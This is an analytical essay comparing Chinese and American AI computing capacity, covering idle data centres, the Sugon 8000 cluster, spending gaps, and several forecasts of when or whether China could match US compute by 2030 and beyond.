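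Moving work also means moving data. A petabyte of training data (a million gigabytes) takes more than nine days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. At 400 gigabits per second, the speed that Chinese telecoms companies are introducing on their main routes, it takes less than six hours. The yearly rent for a long-distance link has also dropped, from over a million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000, according to the financial newspaper 中国证券报 (China Securities Journal) (2026).

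Different chips are harder to combine. A program written for Nvidia's CUDA software needs converting and testing before it runs on Huawei's CANN. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* identifies this as one of the main hurdles. A cloud service can hide the difference from someone who only wants answers from a popular model, because its engineers can prepare that model for each chip in advance. It can't easily do this for a company training a new model with its own code.

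Splitting one training job between distant centres is harder still, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In a test by the telecoms company China Unicom, chips up to 300 kilometres apart trained a model at over 95% of the speed of a single cluster, according to CAICT. China Mobile reported over 98% in a separate test with a model of 70 billion parameters. But the operators ran these tests under controlled conditions, and Xinjiang is thousands of kilometres from Shanghai.

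Sales on local platforms give an idea of how much capacity such a network might sell. A platform in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, connects 20 computing centres with a total of 3,555 petaFLOPS. By November 2025 it had served 17 companies and made 24 million yuan ($3.5 million) in sales. That is about $1,000 for each petaFLOPS, which is roughly the capacity of one H100. At the rents Dylan Patel gave for American data centres, an H100 would earn $13,000 to $20,000 a year. The centres may have other customers, and Chinese rents may be lower, but the platform itself was selling very little of their capacity.

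Larger schemes are planned. The Chongqing government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) aims to make 100,000 petaFLOPS of AI compute available through one scheduling system by 2027, partly by using centres in Xinjiang. Dowson Tong, head of Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal that matching different jobs to different machines is a very complex problem, and that a computing network involves much more than adding up capacity.

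### Surplus and shortage in 2026

Demand for AI services rose sharply in 2026, but it didn't fill every centre. The best evidence of the demand is that large technology companies ran short of compute. Tong said that Tencent had never had quite enough compute, and that the shortage was limiting its customers' use of AI models. Tencent's capital spending grew by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, because the company couldn't buy the chips it wanted.

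Tencent would presumably have rented the idle public capacity if it had suited the company's work. Liang's *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (July 2026) found that China lacked advanced capacity while some of its lower- and mid-tier capacity was underused. Liang blamed incompatible software, weak coordination between buyers and sellers, and poor scheduling.

The same was true in November. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," said Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). The experts in the article described mismatches between regions, kinds of chip and times of day. A chip that is busy at nine in the evening may sit idle at four in the morning, and higher yearly demand won't change that unless some of the work is run overnight.

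Commercial data centres are more fully used than public ones. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps over 1,000 Chinese data centres and rejects the idea that "China is empty" as a lazy assumption. It finds that a single technology company leases a fifth of the national capacity. The researchers' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this data and so gains from showing that other estimates are wrong, but its count of individual buildings is more detailed than four anonymous opinions. Customers have yet to move into some commercial space. Sean reports that VNET, another large operator, had 330 megawatts not yet in use in November.

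Some state-backed centres are in use. Ma suggests that Chinese technology companies rely on them as much as on their own data centres, which would help explain why American companies spend about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as Chinese companies do.

Local governments have started building again. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties across China competing for data centres, some winning projects from major cities, amid concern about overbuilding. No one has published a national utilisation rate for 2026. The old figure of 20 to 30% is probably too low for centres with good chips but may still be about right for the worst ones.

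### Sugon 8000

The most prominent recent test is Sugon 8000, a cluster in the central city of Zhengzhou that opened in July 2026. Its 100,000 accelerator cards, the boards that hold AI chips, are all Chinese. According to 日照新闻网's *曙光8000上线首周即需求爆满，国产十万卡AI基础设施进入规模应用* (2026), it reached full load within a week of opening, with more than 150,000 jobs a day and a peak of over 500,000.

In the business column *首周应用爆满，曙光8000跨过产业化门槛*, 伯虎财经 (2026) took this as proof that China had always had enough demand for computing but had lacked computing that was stable and easy to use. That is plausible, since Sugon's engineers had adapted more than 300 applications before the opening, and many local centres neglected this kind of preparation.

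But the claim of a full load comes from the company that built the cluster, which doesn't define "full". The number of jobs doesn't show whether the cluster is full either. Its 100,000 cards can supply 2.4 million card-hours a day. To fill it, 150,000 jobs would have to use an average of 16 card-hours each. If they used only one each, the cluster would be about 6% busy.

Some of the demand may also depend on cheap offers. Sugon 8000 is part of the national supercomputing internet, a state-backed service that connects computing centres with 250,000 accelerator cards in total. The service offers each new user a starter package of 200 card-hours, according to *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用* (2026) in the Communist Party newspaper 人民日报 (People's Daily). It had over 1.4 million users in July. 人民網日本語版's *国家スパコンインターネット、1日平均ジョブ数が30万件突破* (2026) reports that by mid-September it had over 1.7 million and was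 handling 300,000 jobs a day. If the 300,000 new users had all used their 200 hours, they would have filled a cluster of Sugon 8000's size for 25 days. Most probably used much less, but the user count is still a poor guide to how many would pay full price.

The cluster also does quite different work from a typical AI data centre. *国之重器！* (赵, 2026) describes ten leading uses that Sugon presented in October, including simulations of trillions of atoms, a rocket's exhaust, ocean currents and the evolution of the universe. Several use AI in a scientific calculation, and one is an AI weather model, but none involves training a large language model. Cao Zhennan, a Sugon vice-president, declined to say that China had solved the problem of making its own hardware, and IT168's *从“算得快”到“算得准又用得上”* (2026) concludes that the next challenge is software, ease of use and operation.

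Sugon 8000 could still be useful for ordinary AI services. Li was told that it could meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for tokens if it were used only for that. At that rate, serving the whole country would take 1 to 2 million cards like those in Sugon 8000, which is about the number of AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. There is therefore enough demand to fill many centres, provided that their chips can run these services.

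### Raising utilisation from 25% to 60%

The gain from filling idle centres depends on how many chips they hold. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official total of 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that total is in 16-bit arithmetic, as CAICT's national totals are, it equals about 1.6 million H100e.

Suppose that all those chips were 25% used and that better software and scheduling raised the rate to 60%:

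*1.6 million × (60% − 25%) = 560,000 H100e of extra useful work*

Dylan Patel's figures have the United States adding about 16 million H100e in 2026. At the same 60% utilization rate, that is 9.6 million H100e of useful compute. The Chinese gain is about 6% of that, or three weeks of American additions.

Even this is too generous, because the low utilisation rates were for public centres, not the chips that Alibaba or ByteDance run for themselves. The table repeats the calculation for other stocks of chips. The first is the Institute for Progress's estimate for October 2026, excluding chips rented abroad. The third assumes a third of the official total is in underused public centres. The last counts each card in the national supercomputing internet as 0.6 H100e, the average for Huawei's 2026 chips.

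| Stock that goes from 25% to 60% | H100e | Extra useful work | Equivalent American additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in China, October 2026 | 3.6 million | 1.26 million | 48 days |
| Official total, end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 560,000 | 21 days |
| A third of the official total | 530,000 | 190,000 | 7 days |
| Cards in the national supercomputing internet | 150,000 | 53,000 | 2 days |

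If the United States added only 6 gigawatts in 2026, the lowest estimate, the equivalents would be about three and a half times as long, and the official total would equal about 11 weeks of US additions.

The extra useful work from China's chips should be compared with the work done by all the chips America installs, allowing for the time those chips sit idle. Comparisons often ignore that idle time, which makes the Chinese gain look 40% smaller than it is. Raising use from 25% to 60% gets 2.4 times as much work from the same Chinese chips, but quoting only that ratio can make the gain seem larger than it is, because the ratio leaves out the size of the stock.

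The gain would still be worthwhile for China. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, which would do about 530,000 H100e of useful work at 60% utilization. Filling a third of the official stock would therefore add as much useful computing as four more months of Huawei production, without using any scarce memory.

### A reserve, or buildings without chips

Sixth Tone compares China's idle centres to the optical fibre that American companies laid during the internet boom of the 1990s. By some estimates, 85 to 95% of that fibre was unused after the crash, but it later gave companies such as Google and Netflix cheap connections. On this view, the idle centres are a reserve, and Chinese start-ups will eventually find uses for cheap computing that investors have already paid for.

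The comparison works better for buildings and power lines than for chips. Fibre laid in 1999 was still useful ten years later, but AI chips fall behind quickly, so idle ones are a reserve only if someone uses them soon. With the world's stock of compute growing 3.3 times a year, a chip's share of it will fall to about 9% of its starting level after two years of sitting idle.

Huang seems to have meant the buildings when he spoke of empty, fully powered data centres. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026) takes his remark as evidence that China has already solved its energy problem, and says that its real bottleneck is chips. On that view, the empty buildings provide spare space and power but no spare compute.

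This reserve could be large. If 37% of China's racks were empty at the end of 2025, the share the official figure implies for the hubs in 2024, about 12 of the country's 32 gigawatts of data centre capacity had no equipment. Filling that capacity at the Horinger rate of 400,000 H100e per gigawatt would take 4.7 million H100e, more than five times Huawei's 2026 output.

Many of those racks would also need rebuilding. Dividing 32 gigawatts among China's 13.73 million racks gives an average of 2.3 kilowatts each, while Huawei's CloudMatrix uses about 35 kilowatts per rack. An owner could give one AI rack the power meant for 15 ordinary ones and install stronger cooling. That would be quicker than building a new data centre, but the owner would still have to wait for the chips.

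## Projecting the balance to 2030

Chinese companies may fill many of those buildings by 2030, but American companies will keep adding chips too. Forecasts of the resulting balance range from Musk's prediction of overwhelming Chinese dominance to one that China will have about 15% of the world's AI compute in 2031. The forecasters disagree mainly about whether a shortage of chips, electricity or money will matter most.

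### How to build a projection

A projection starts from the compute a country has now and adds what it installs each year:

*Next year's compute = this year's compute − retired chips + (gigawatts added × quality weight)*

The quality weight adjusts data-centre capacity for how much computing the chips do per gigawatt. If a gigawatt of Chinese data centres does 40% as much computing as a gigawatt of American ones, it counts as 0.4 weighted gigawatts. The energy penalty of 2.5 for Huawei's CloudMatrix gives this weight (1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4). Projections to 2030 can ignore retired chips because the stock is growing so fast that old chips make up little of it.

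Chips, electricity and money each limit how many data centres a country can install in a year, and the tightest limit sets the pace. Anyone who projects growth from the electricity trend alone is assuming that chips and money will keep up.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Dylan Patel said he expected the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. He agreed that the total would pass 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028, with China at 30 or less. The table uses these figures and assumes that 70% of the 200 gigawatts are in the United States, which matches the US share of new capacity in 2026.

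| End of 2028 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres | 140 GW | 30 GW |
| Quality weight | 1 | 0.4 |
| Weighted total | 140 GW | 12 GW |

The American lead would be nearly 12 to 1, up from about 8 to 1 in Epoch AI's count of chips by location.

Both totals are probably too high. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, so Dylan Patel's additions bring the world total to 180, not 200, and the American share to 126. China started 2026 with about 3.5 gigawatts. If China gets less than 10% of new capacity in 2026 and 2027, as Patel expects, it will have under 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and would need to add more than 18 in 2028 to reach 30. He expects Chinese factories to supply chips for only 5 to 10 gigawatts that year, so the 30 gigawatts are best read as an upper limit.

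The weight of 0.4 may also overstate China's compute, because it is based on systems from 2025 and Nvidia's chips have since improved faster than Huawei's. At a weight of 0.2, which matches the upper estimate of Huawei's energy penalty, China's 30 gigawatts would count as 6 and the American lead would be 23 to 1.

Forecasts for all types of data centre make the two countries look much closer. Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026) gives IEA figures of 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China at the end of 2025, rising to 100 and 67 by 2030. China's capacity grows faster, at 19% a year against 14%, but the gap still widens from 24 to 33 gigawatts. Even if all of these data centres held AI chips, China's would count as 27 weighted gigawatts and the American lead would be 3.7 to 1.

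The IEA's figures also conflict with Dylan Patel's. He expects American AI data centres alone to reach about 140 gigawatts two years before the IEA expects all American data centres to reach 100. If the IEA is right, the United States will build far less than the AI industry expects.

### Forecasts in which the United States stays ahead

Dylan Patel expects Chinese chip production to rise sharply from 2028, as SMIC and CXMT finish new factories. When Dwarkesh Patel asked whether China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, Dylan Patel called it "completely reasonable" and said some of the chips could be imported. He estimated that 50 gigawatts of mostly Chinese chips would be equivalent to about 20 gigawatts of American ones.

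That answer is hard to reconcile with his forecast that the whole world will add 90 to 100 gigawatts in 2029. If China added 50, the rest of the world would add 40 to 50, less than in 2028. He was probably describing what China could achieve, without subtracting it from the world total.

His own firm's data don't yet show a build-out of that size. Everlyn and colleagues count about 20 gigawatts of Chinese data centre projects with completion dates and another 30 gigawatts that companies have only announced, for computing of every kind. This doesn't rule out 50 gigawatts in 2029, because China often completes a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, and developers may not have announced projects that far ahead.

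Dylan Patel's forecast assumes that nothing slows the American AI companies. If regulators stopped them from releasing their best models, they would earn less from each megawatt and couldn't pay as much for new compute. The forecast also assumes that AI advances quickly. Over a longer period, he expects China to catch up "drastically" in semiconductors, partly because it subsidises the industry more than all other countries combined.

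Europe 2031 forecasts slower growth for everyone, with about 370 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide in 2031 and annual growth slowing from a factor of 2.2 to 1.25. In this forecast, China's share rises from about 11% to 15%, while the United States has a little under 70%. That gives China about 56 gigawatts, or 22 when weighted at 0.4, against roughly 255 for the United States.

The slowdown comes mainly from the limited supply of ASML's EUV machines. Europe 2031 assumes that the world will have about 700 by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce enough chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031, a little more than the forecast requires. China can't buy these machines, so the shortage slows American growth more than Chinese growth. In the project's optimistic scenario, Europe triples its share, so the project's writers have an interest in showing that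 compute matters but little reason to favour China or the United States.

Europe 2031 bases its estimate of China's share on unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. In 2025 the group's *Why America Wins* predicted that China would keep about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips through 2027 and the United States about 75%. The group argued that energy would not be a big obstacle for American companies by 2027 or 2028, because a company needs the power only once it has the chips.

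The AI Futures Project was less confident about the 2030s. It thought China might make large numbers of its own chips early in that decade if the United States kept enforcing export controls poorly. Strict enforcement, extended to chipmaking tools and components, could delay this until the late 2030s. The project thought enforcement could determine whether the United States has a slight lead in AI that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or a strong lead that lasts beyond 2035.

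It also warned that a national total may not show how much compute one project controls. If China put two-thirds of its chips into a single national project, that project would have 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20% for the largest American company. China could therefore compete in training a leading model while far behind in total compute.

Epoch AI's forecast is the most pessimistic about Chinese production, though it covers only Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Dylan Patel's forecast of 5 to 10 gigawatts of Chinese chips in 2028 would count as 2 to 4 weighted gigawatts, or 3 to 6% of everything the world adds that year. The two forecasts cover different sets of companies, but much of the difference depends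 on how soon CXMT can make good memory in large quantities.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios that depend on American policy. In the first, the United States tightens export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second, loopholes stay open or controls loosen, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese chip production remains weak in both scenarios, but China gets closer in the second by using American chips and models.

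Anthropic counts cheap energy among China's strengths but doesn't consider it enough to change the outcome. It cites an estimate that if the United States tightened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and has long lobbied for these controls, so the scenarios support a policy that would help its business. The scenarios also focus more on the quality of models than on the amount of compute.

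Part of the first scenario has already happened. After the United States restricted Chinese access to overseas data centres in November, several of China's largest technology companies began moving money to domestic chips. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia computing budget. The AI developer Moonshot warned that losing overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. The money should help Chinese chipmakers expand, but it can't quickly replace the lost computing.

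Past forecasts have been both too low and too high. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reported a forecast by the market research firm IDC that China would have 1,037 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025 and 2,782 in 2028. The official total for 2025 was 1,590, over 50% higher than forecast. The AI Futures Project expected China to keep 15% of the world's chips, but the best estimate for the end of 2025 was already down to about 9% because the rest of the world grew faster.

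### Forecasts in which China takes the lead

Musk made his prediction on the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis in January 2026. climateerinvest's *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world'* (2026), a blog post that carries Business Insider's report, says he based it on "current trends". He expected China to have more power than anyone else and "probably" more chips, but gave no date for either.

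China's electricity output is growing quickly, but its share of new AI data centres has fallen sharply since 2022. Musk's prediction therefore depends on a break in that trend, which he expected once China managed to "figure out the chips".

One of his electricity figures was also too high. investingLive reports that he said China could generate roughly three times as much electricity as America in 2026. China generated 2.4 times as much in 2025, and growth of about 5% would raise that only to about 2.5. He may have been thinking of installed capacity, which is about three times the American total.

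Later that month in Davos, Musk said that outside China, "we'll be producing more chips than we can turn on" very soon, perhaps within the year, according to Fortune. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, he argued that chip production was growing exponentially while electricity output outside China was almost flat. His argument works only if data centres can neither find power within the existing supply nor generate their own. Some American projects have been late, but by Dylan Patel's figures, companies were still adding 14 to 21 gigawatts in 2026.

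By July, Musk was more cautious. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he said there was a "good chance" Chinese companies would become "the leaders at some point". This prediction was about AI companies rather than national compute, and again he gave no date. He now described advanced chips as the obstacle and said China was closer than most people realised to making its own lithography machines.

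Musk has a commercial interest in the idea that electricity on Earth is running out, because his company SpaceX plans to put data centres in space. SpaceX is also one of the largest builders of data centres on Earth. Sataua (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*, reports that the company spent nearly $16 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026.

AllMind's *Can China achieve AI supremacy?* summarises a March 2026 analysis by the research and brokerage firm Bernstein. It puts China's AI compute at about 5 zettaFLOPS and America's at about 35. (A zettaFLOPS is a million petaFLOPS.) Bernstein estimated that China could match the United States by 2035. If a power shortage held back American data centres, China could have more than three times as much by then.

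To close a 7-to-1 gap in ten years, China's compute would have to grow about 21% faster than America's every year (7 to the power of 1/10 is 1.21). If American compute doubled in a year, China's would have to grow by a factor of 2.4. To reach three times the American total in the same ten years, China's compute would have to grow about 36% faster each year. To reach parity by the end of 2030, it would have to grow 48% faster each year.

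If China caught up steadily and reached parity in 2035, the United States would still have about 2.6 times as much compute as China at the end of 2030. Bernstein's main scenario therefore doesn't support the claim that China will lead by then.

The scenario also depends on better chips. Bernstein estimated that Chinese AI chips were about 25% as power-efficient as American ones, and thought this could rise above 50% by 2035. Doubling the chips' efficiency would add as much compute as doubling the capacity of China's data centres. But American chips are also improving, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind in performance per chip in 2027.

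Bernstein recommends shares in SMIC, Cambricon and five other Chinese chip-industry companies that stand to gain from this kind of growth. That doesn't make its figures wrong, and in its newer report, from December, Bernstein identifies domestic chip supply as the main bottleneck.

| Forecast | Made | China's position | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | January 2026 | Far ahead of the rest of the world, no date | Power limits other countries, and China solves its chip problem |
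| Bernstein, main scenario | March 2026 | Equal to the US by 2035 | Chinese chips close much of the efficiency gap |
| Bernstein, American power shortage | March 2026 | Over three times the US by 2035 | The same, and American growth slows sharply |
| Dylan Patel | August 2026 | At most 30 GW of over 200 in 2028 | Nothing slows American companies |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | About 15% of gigawatts in 2031 | EUV machines limit world growth |
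| AI Futures Project | 2025 | About 15% through 2027 | The US enforces export controls no better than before |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei three to four years behind until at least 2030 | Memory stays scarce |

The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because most of those showing an American lead end by 2031, while Bernstein projects a Chinese lead in 2035. Musk's forecast is the only one without a date, so it can't be disproved by 2030.

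### The gap in spending

Goldman Sachs forecasts that American companies will outspend the largest Chinese ones by about eight to one in 2026. Its forecasts, reported in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, are more than $750 billion for Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and about $100 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu.

The ratio falls when the count includes more Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September, estimates that China's AI spending, including by telecoms companies, will be $139 billion in 2026, against about $800 billion in the United States. That is a ratio of nearly six to one. The credit rating agency Moody's also found a ratio of roughly six to one, according to Caixin Global.

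Goldman Sachs cautions that its eight-to-one ratio understates China's computing power, because data centres cost less to build in China and the government leads much of the spending. The government plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, or about $59 billion a year. Adding all of that to the four companies' spending would reduce the ratio to just under five to one. Cheap construction makes less difference for AI, since most of the money goes on computing equipment, which costs nearly as much per gigawatt in China as in the United States.

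Dividing spending by the cost of a gigawatt gives a rough check on other forecasts. In 2026, China's $139 billion would buy 3.7 gigawatts at $38 billion each, and America's $800 billion would buy 18 at $45 billion each. These results are close to Dylan Patel's forecasts of under 3 gigawatts for China and about 21 for America.

Yicai Global's *China's AI Capex to Reach USD547 Billion by 2030* reports Bernstein's latest forecast, in which China's annual spending rises from $81 billion in 2025 to $547 billion in 2030, while America's reaches nearly $1.9 trillion. China's spending would grow from 15% to 29% of America's. By the same method, those sums would buy about 14 gigawatts in China and 42 in the United States in 2030 at today's costs. With China's chips weighted at 0.4, the United States would still add seven times as much compute as China that year.

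China's spending grows faster in this forecast, at 46% a year against 29%. But the gap in dollars almost triples, from about $460 billion to $1.35 trillion. If both growth rates continued after 2030, Chinese spending would not catch up until about 2040.

Analysts disagree about whether money or chips will hold China back. Bernstein says the bottleneck is chip supply, not funding. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Logan Wright of Rhodium Group told the New York Times that financing "will be probably more decisive" in the long run. Rhodium Group found that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue from Chinese AI labs covers less than 8% of the year's AI spending.

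Both could be right, at different times. Bernstein expects China's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 430,000 in 2030. If half of those wafers went to AI chips, half the dies worked and each chip used two dies, China could make about 52 million chips a year. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would draw about 77 gigawatts. Installing them would cost about $2.9 trillion at today's prices, more than five times what Bernstein expects China to spend. If the factories expand that fast, money or memory will become the tighter limit.

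The Chinese government could respond by ordering state banks and companies to pay for more data centres. Bernstein says local government bonds could support nearly 5 trillion yuan ($749 billion) of investment over five years, if 5% of certain new bonds went to AI data centres and covered a fifth of each project's cost. That averages $150 billion a year, a large sum for China but less than a tenth of what Bernstein expects the United States to spend in 2030. Rhodium Group expects state money to go mainly to chipmaking rather than AI labs.

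American companies face financial limits too. Dylan Patel estimates that adding 100 gigawatts a year would cost $5 trillion for computing equipment, or $7 to $10 trillion including the buildings and power plants for the following years. Bernstein's $1.9 trillion would pay for less than half of those gigawatts. The combined free cash flow of five large American technology companies fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and they have borrowed heavily to keep building. If lenders lost confidence, the American build-out could slow even with plenty of electricity.

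### The balance at the end of 2030

These forecasts give several possible balances for the end of 2030. The first two rows start from 140 weighted gigawatts in the United States and 12 in China at the end of 2028, and add two years of construction. The last row uses Europe 2031's forecast for 2031.

| Source of the additions | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel: US adds 70% of 95 GW a year, China adds 50 GW a year | 273 GW | 52 GW | 5 to 1 |
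| Bernstein's spending at today's costs | 215 GW | 22 GW | 10 to 1 |
| Europe 2031 | 255 GW | 22 GW | 11 to 1 |

None of these cases comes close to parity. The first row is generous to China because it counts 50 gigawatts in both 2029 and 2030 and adds them to the world total. If they were part of the 95 gigawatts instead, American additions would be smaller and the lead would be about 4 to 1.

### When China could catch up

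A crossover calculation shows how far the assumptions would have to change. At the end of 2028, the gap is 128 weighted gigawatts (140 − 12). Suppose that the United States then stops adding compute altogether, while China adds 50 gigawatts a year, worth 20:

*128 ÷ 20 = 6.4 years*

China would catch up in mid-2035. If the United States started from 126 gigawatts, the lower total that Dylan Patel's yearly additions imply, China would catch up only about eight months earlier.

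To catch up by the end of 2030, China would have to add 64 weighted gigawatts a year, or 160 gigawatts of Chinese chips. That is far more than Dylan Patel expects the whole world to add in 2029. At 1.5 kilowatts each, it would take about 107 million chips a year, roughly 70 times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. It would cost about $6 trillion a year, 11 times Bernstein's forecast for Chinese spending in 2030.

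Power would also run short. China would have 350 gigawatts of AI data centres, more than the 280 gigawatts that Rhodium Group's analysts thought it could power by 2030. Weak chips use so much electricity for the computing they do that even China's grid would struggle to make up for them on this scale.

All of that assumes no American growth for two years. If the United States instead added 66 gigawatts a year, China would need to add about 325 gigawatts a year to catch up by the end of 2030.

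The next table starts with the 2035 case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change after the end of 2028 | Gap shrinks each year by | China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| None: US adds nothing, China adds 50 GW at a weight of 0.4 | 20 GW | Mid-2035 |
| Chinese chips have a weight of 0.25 | 12.5 GW | 2039 |
| Chinese chips have a weight of 0.6 | 30 GW | Early 2033 |
| China adds 100 GW a year | 40 GW | Early 2032 |
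| China also imports 20 GW of American chips a year | 40 GW | Early 2032 |
| US adds 10 GW a year | 10 GW | Late 2041 |
| US adds 20 GW a year | 0 | Never |
| US adds 50 GW a year | Gap grows by 30 GW | Never |

The crossover date depends most on American growth. Doubling China's additions brings the crossover forward by about three years, but if the United States adds just 20 gigawatts a year, China never catches up. The United States adds about that much in 2026, by Dylan Patel's figures. China would therefore catch up only if American growth slowed severely or Chinese production grew well beyond 50 gigawatts a year.

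The date of an American slowdown also matters, because the American stock is growing quickly. Based on the 2026 figures, the United States will end the year with about 35 to 42 gigawatts of AI data centres. If it added nothing after that, and China still reached 12 weighted gigawatts at the end of 2028 and then added 20 a year, China would catch up in the first half of 2030. If American growth stopped a year later, China would catch up around the start of 2032. On these assumptions, China could lead by 2030 only if the American build-out stopped almost immediately.

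Even then, the factories in Taiwan would keep making chips, and American companies would probably install many of them in Europe, Asia or the Gulf. China could therefore host more compute than the United States while American companies still owned more than Chinese companies.

Imports could also change the balance quickly. Each gigawatt of Nvidia chips that goes to China instead of the United States narrows the gap by two gigawatts, because China gains one and the United States loses one. But to draw level, China would need to take 55 of the 66 gigawatts that the United States would otherwise add in each of 2029 and 2030, on top of making 50 gigawatts a year of its own. At today's prices, those imports would cost about $2.5 trillion a year.

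Chip sales on the scale that governments have discussed would help China more than they would shift the balance between the countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would need about 4 gigawatts of power, including cooling. They would help Chinese developers train better models, but would close only about 3% of the gap in 2028.

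Without large imports or an American slowdown, China would need many years of rapid growth to catch up. Suppose the United States adds 50 gigawatts a year from 2029, while China also adds 50 in 2029 and increases its additions by 40% every year after that. At a weight of 0.4, China would catch up around the end of 2035, the same year as in Bernstein's main scenario. But it would have to add 376 gigawatts in 2035 alone. Its AI data centres would then need about 1,220 gigawatts, slightly more than the average output of all China's power plants in 2025. Chips twice as efficient would halve that, so China's electricity could help it overtake the United States in the 2030s only if its chips improved a great deal first.
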